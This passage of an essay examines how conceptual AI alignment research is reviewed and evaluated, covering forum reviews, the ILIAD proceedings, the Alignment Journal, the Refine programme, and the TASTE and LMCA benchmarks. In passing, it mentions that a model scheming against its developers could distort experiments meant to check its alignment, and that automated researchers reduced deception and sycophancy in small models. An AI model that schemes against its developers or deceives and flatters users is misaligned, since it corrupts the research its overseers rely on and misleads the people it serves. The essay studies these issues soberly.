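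Shimi, Collman and Perret first reviewed a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about how soon transformative AI might arrive. Kokotajlo started from Ajeya Cotra's forecast of how much more computing power than in 2020 would be needed to build such a system with the ideas of 2020. Cotra gave a 50% chance that a trillion times more would be enough. Kokotajlo described several things one could do with that much computing power and argued that the chance should be higher, perhaps 80%. In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, the reviewers objected that the post mattered only if computing power could grow a trillionfold in a short time, a claim Kokotajlo had not defended.

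Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe it would. He argued that anyone who raises the chance for a trillionfold increase in computing power should usually also raise it for smaller increases, including those that might come soon. Shimi admitted he had misread a key sentence, but still didn't see why a scenario that needs a trillionfold increase should change anyone's mind about a millionfold one.

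Another participant then used two coins to show what was missing. Suppose you score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin is heads and 3 if it is tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of a 1 is still 50%. Spreading the lost 25% over the other scores in proportion would wrongly raise it to two-thirds. Similarly, ruling out the highest estimates of the computing power needed may do little to raise the probability of the lowest ones. Kokotajlo agreed that the result depends on what else one believes, and gave reasons why most readers should still shift some of their confidence to the lower estimates. The review had been wrong about the post's main assumption, but the author could correct it because it was public, and the discussion that followed uncovered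 a gap in the argument.

Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda on teaching AI systems norms when no single source of feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was language, which children learn without a perfect standard to copy. The reviewers replied that a language has no single standard of correct use, only different norms for journalism, fiction and so on. They also noted that Demski had not argued in the post that his requirements were critical for safety, though he did in a later one.

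No official process followed. When LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's parent site, held its annual review of posts from 2021, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a...* was still encouraging people to use the review as a test bed. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was not optimistic. He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused, but he argued that reviewers could correct this only if they reasoned better than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers didn't need to make fewer mistakes than the authors, only different ones. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

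He also expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether a line of work was worth doing instead of examining its details, a doubt that is harder to answer than his first. He said researchers often agree on a paper's technical claims but not on whether the work makes progress on alignment. Shah gave authors detailed feedback privately, but doing so in public would take him perhaps ten times as much work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

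### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The next attempt began at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that about 120 people attended in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers thought that academic publishing still had no good venue for conceptual, abstract and long-term research. They released nine workshop papers, but *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that the process went badly. It took more than eight months, and the organisers thought it should take at most two. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to hold every paper to the same standard. The organisers did get enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and they considered the overall quality good.

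For the second issue, tied to the 2025 conference, they planned to post submissions publicly during review and let anyone send in a review. They offered reviewers about $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. Unlike Shimi, they kept the discussion confidential and the reviewers anonymous at first, so that people would be honest. Instead of the full exchange, readers would get a "reviewer abstract" alongside the authors' own, written by one reviewer for a further $100 and drawing on the whole discussion. The instructions asked for 150 to 500 words with no overall verdict, and told the reviewer to describe problems instead of calling something weak.

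Daniel Herrmann's abstract of another paper by Demski shows how useful this can be for conceptual work, since it tells readers more than a bare acceptance would. The paper is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asks when an agent that reasons this way would choose to keep doing so. Herrmann explains that Demski first defines a "fair" decision problem, roughly one that penalises an agent only for its decisions, and then proves that under certain conditions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. He warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers who want new mathematics may be disappointed by the proofs. In his view, the paper's contribution is conceptual clarification. He also points out that the paper's treatment of copies of an agent suits updateless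 theories better than their rivals, which limits its use as a neutral test between them.

The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over these abstracts, but there were very few. First reports arrived promptly, but follow-up replies were slow. The organisers put the cost at about $850 a paper, for two or three reviews and an abstract. When they reported these results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the payments. The conference also had deadlines, so the prompt reports are weak evidence that paying reviewers helps.

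### The Alignment Journal

Some of the same people founded the Alignment Journal in 2026, with a larger budget for reviewers. One proposed pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledged that payment might look odd to other academics and that some government employees can't accept it. They planned to let researchers nominate themselves to review papers that interested them, to avoid the mismatches of the first ILIAD issue. Reviewers may use language models, and the editors may also commission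 an AI report on each paper. They would probably withhold that report until the reviewers had filed their own, so that it didn't sway them.

The Alignment Journal accepts papers on three criteria:

- **Correctness:** the claims must be worthy of belief, and authors must put serious caveats where readers will see them, such as in the abstract.
- **Insight:** the paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough.
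- **Value:** for at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The third criterion offers a way around Shah's doubt, since reviewers don't have to agree on which approach to alignment is best. They only have to find that a paper matters a great deal to some people in the field. But a small school could then keep certifying work that nobody outside it values, the same danger as in judging research only by the standards of its own strategy.

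The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Their examples are a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". An argument therefore needn't be mathematical, which fits Shimi's view that informal clarification can be progress. The editors also want more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain.

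Turner's power-seeking theorems would easily count as the right kind of claim. But checking the proofs would not have revealed the objection he later raised, that real training need not produce the optimal agents the theorems describe. A reviewer would have had to notice this and insist on a prominent caveat.

The editors decline many kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers. These include benchmarks and datasets, evaluations of models' capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also decline surveys without deep synthesis, and research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. But they welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading models, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a paper like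 OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra, which measured a troubling tendency without finding its exact cause. The journal's boundary differs slightly from Shimi's, since an experiment qualifies if it tests a general claim.

One reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that was unclear even to its author but tried to make progress on what really matters. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were of this kind. Riedel, a physicist and one of the two managing editors, answered that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. He also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective criteria, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that actually matters, and he invited someone to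 compile a list of papers that would make the case for philosophy.

The editors later published a scope that lists moral philosophy and decision theory among the subjects they especially welcome. Philosophers can therefore submit, but the demand for precision rules out most of what the reader had in mind. Some of that work is deconfusion at its earliest stage, when nobody can yet state the idea clearly enough to refute it. Authors will probably keep posting it on forums.

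### Carey's conditions in 2026

The editors first invited selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It is unclear whether they kept to that date or have published anything.

Carey's condition about editors is the closest of his four to being met. The senior editors include Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, and Andrew Saxe, a professor at University College London. Whether six editors fit Carey's description depends on their tenure, citations and how committed to alignment he would judge them to be. The condition about a worse rival was a reason to act first, and it matters less now that a journal exists.

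AI safety has grown. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This figure counts people who want to enter the field, whereas Carey's condition compares the field's papers with those in causal inference. The same article describes a community with its own funders, training programmes and forums, and reports complaints that its members reinvent methods other researchers already have. This isolation developed without a dedicated journal, so Manheim's advice against founding one did not prevent it. The new journal may reduce it, since the editors want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

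For conceptual research, the most important condition is that great papers have nowhere to be published, and this is the condition with the least evidence. Carey was right that mainstream venues would open up further. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025) invited alignment papers to one of the largest AI conferences, but that doesn't show how much conceptual work the track accepts. ILIAD's nine papers show that people are producing such work. But the organisers let authors publish elsewhere as well, so the number doesn't show how many of the papers a top conference would have rejected. The Alignment Journal's editors could find out by asking authors where they had previously submitted their papers.

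## Tests of whether people and AI models can pick good research

In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. He wanted to find people who might start new lines of conceptual research and help them do it. This meant choosing people before they had done the research, whereas a journal chooses among finished papers.

### Refine

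Shimi thought alignment needed many more approaches, because none of the existing ones looked like a full solution. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he gave three reasons why few people started new ones. Most newcomers learned from an established researcher and absorbed that researcher's way of seeing the problem. Others believed they first had to master mathematics, machine learning or the whole alignment literature. Anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

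Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators. He selected applicants first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to unusual ideas, and last for their understanding of alignment. Of the five participants, two knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and on Shimi's ideas, including productive mistakes and epistemological vigilance.

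For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked at what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about the failure. The participant then pursued any good questions the discussion had raised or, if the idea led nowhere, wrote it up and began another. Shimi was the only mentor. He had avoided specialists because he feared they would pull people towards their own agendas.

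Five established researchers agreed to look at some of the output and say whether it excited them: Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth. Shimi also named all but Kumar as examples of the kind of researcher he hoped to produce, one with their own radically different agenda.

By that standard, Refine failed, scoring 0 out of 5 in Shimi's retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (Conjecture, 2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had helped them more than what they would have done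 otherwise.

Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the target hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was weak in at least one trait that he now thought essential, such as generating ideas or tolerating the hardships of independent work. He also wished he had begun with a broad overview of the field and with exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

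These explanations are plausible, but a single cohort of five is too small to test them. A programme that turned one participant in five into the kind of researcher Shimi wanted would produce none in a cohort of five about a third of the time. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows what similar people would have done with three months' pay and no programme. Finally, the programme aimed for novelty, and the two participants whose research resembled existing approaches may have been doing better work than someone with a wholly original agenda that was wrong.

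The outside assessments could have helped with that last problem. Shimi wrote that several alignment researchers thought the participants had finished with a deep understanding of the alignment problem, but he did not name these researchers or report what they thought of the participants' research. None of the fifteen posts listed on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page is by any of the five assessors.

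Shimi decided against a second cohort of Refine, partly because he had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, which leaves them to work out what would actually solve alignment. He thought that made sense for someone with no ideas of their own, but he had a plan and wanted to work on it. He kept using his 2021 category of conceptual research without arguing for it again. In July he had called conceptual researchers the source of most new approaches, and had described the training programme SERI MATS (now MATS) as a way to staff established agendas. In November he praised the same programme for "scaling conceptual alignment research". Scaling here means producing more researchers, whereas Refine was supposed to produce more varied ones.

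### Starting with the research people can check

Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 essay gave "conceptual alignment research" its narrower meaning, hopes that AI systems will do much of the work. He worries that AI will speed up its own development while alignment still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, so he wants AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. To build it, developers have to be able to tell good research from bad. Otherwise they may train a system to produce work that merely impresses them, or be unable to judge its results.

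Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, researchers try to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, people interpret experiments and argue about them, but further experiments and mathematics usually settle their disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be ordinary science, and is therefore fairly optimistic about automating it.

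He then proposes using the automated researchers to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. They could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for supervising AI, such as splitting a judgement into smaller ones. They could also study what happens inside models, and whether a model that behaves well where people can check it also behaves well where they can't.

Carlsmith's argument depends mostly on the last of these. A supervision method that works on questions with known answers might fail on philosophical ones, and he admits that experiments to reveal such a failure are harder to run. A model that is scheming against its developers could also distort the results. He allows that AI could be good at conceptual research, since he already found models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and they don't have to wait for experiments. But he worries that people may be unable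 to tell how good the work is. Since experts disagree about existing alignment research, he asks whose opinion would define "top-human-expert" work.

The boundary between conceptual and applied research also moves, as the recent experiments on misbehaving models show. This favours Carlsmith's plan, because some of today's conceptual research may become checkable before anyone needs to automate it.

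### Automated researchers and TASTE

By August 2026 there was good evidence for the first part of Carlsmith's plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

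Someone had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, so the agents had a number to improve. Choosing what to work on is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have it. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for experimental safety research, each answering one of 45 questions that a researcher might start from. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

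To estimate how far experts agree, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Across all the judgements, agreement was about what one would get by tossing a coin:

| Judgements | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
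| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| The final test pairs | 77% | 85 |

Discussion alone did not bring the two groups closer together. Agreement rose clearly above chance only among judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a researcher with that confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

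The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree on unusually clear cases, and is weak evidence about two researchers discussing an ordinary proposal. It may even slightly understate agreement on the clear cases, because it often compares scores from two people, one of whom may score more generously than the other.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which Rohin Shah had expected to hamper peer review.

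The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that it has any judgement, because if all nineteen models tested had guessed at random, the best would probably have scored about 60% too. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer is somewhat better evidence. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the other 18. On those 18, models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

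Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, did no better. Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Readers of the LessWrong post that announced *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with people. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

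A third reader objected that Anthropic could use such a test to improve models' research judgement in general, including on capabilities research. The reply distinguished easily verified research from hard-to-verify research, and safety research from capabilities research. Developers will improve models' judgement on easily verified research anyway, because they can score it automatically. It is uncertain how far that improvement carries over to hard-to-verify research, or how far improved judgement on safety research carries over to capabilities research. The reply suggested that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-verify task helped much with others.

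If so, ease of verification matters more for automation than whether research is about safety, and Carlsmith can't count on good judgement in experimental research carrying over to conceptual research by itself. Automated researchers would have to discover better ways to evaluate conceptual work, as he proposes.

### Judging conceptual arguments

Every proposal in TASTE was for an experiment. The nearest equivalent for conceptual work is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of arguments. The questions it covers have no accessible answer and no agreed method, but people can make progress on them by arguing. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, reasoned that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is good.

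One example is a supposed proof that facts alone can imply a moral duty. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only describes what she believes. A better objection is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the first objection 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave the second objection 0.95 or more.

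To check their ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate 52 objections and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of an objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, one of them over how compelling an intuition was. Unlike in TASTE, everyone joined the same discussion, so the raters may have reached some of their final agreement by persuading each other. But their ratings were already fairly close before the discussion. On 209 objections that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's initial ratings by an average of 0.139 on a combined measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, then the best model.

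LMCA has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI risk. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a model's score as the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined LMCA with two smaller tests. One measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent, such as whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. The other is a set of decision-theory questions with correct answers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Models were closest to the ceiling on the decision-theory questions, where Fable 5 got 98% right. This fits Carlsmith's view that AI improves fastest where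 people can check the answers, but scores on the whole index had also risen steadily since late 2024.

Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE. Together, the two results suggest that a model can be good at recognising sound objections but bad at choosing worthwhile projects. The experts also agreed more in their ratings of philosophical arguments than of proposals for experiments, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Carlsmith's division. This is probably because people can judge an argument from the text alone, but to judge a proposal they have to guess what the experiment will find and how much it will matter. On this evidence, the kind of AI report the Alignment Journal may commission would be more useful for finding a flawed step in a paper than for deciding whether the paper is valuable.

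LMCA also has weaknesses. Cooper rated nearly every argument, so a high score largely means agreeing with one person. The raters' own long objections are almost always strong, while those written by AI are more often weak, so a model could do well partly by recognising the style. The raters also judge only objections to existing texts, whereas a test of judgement about conceptual research would have to include choosing between agendas. That would require experts who agree on which agendas are promising, and the researchers in TASTE seldom agreed even about short experimental projects.
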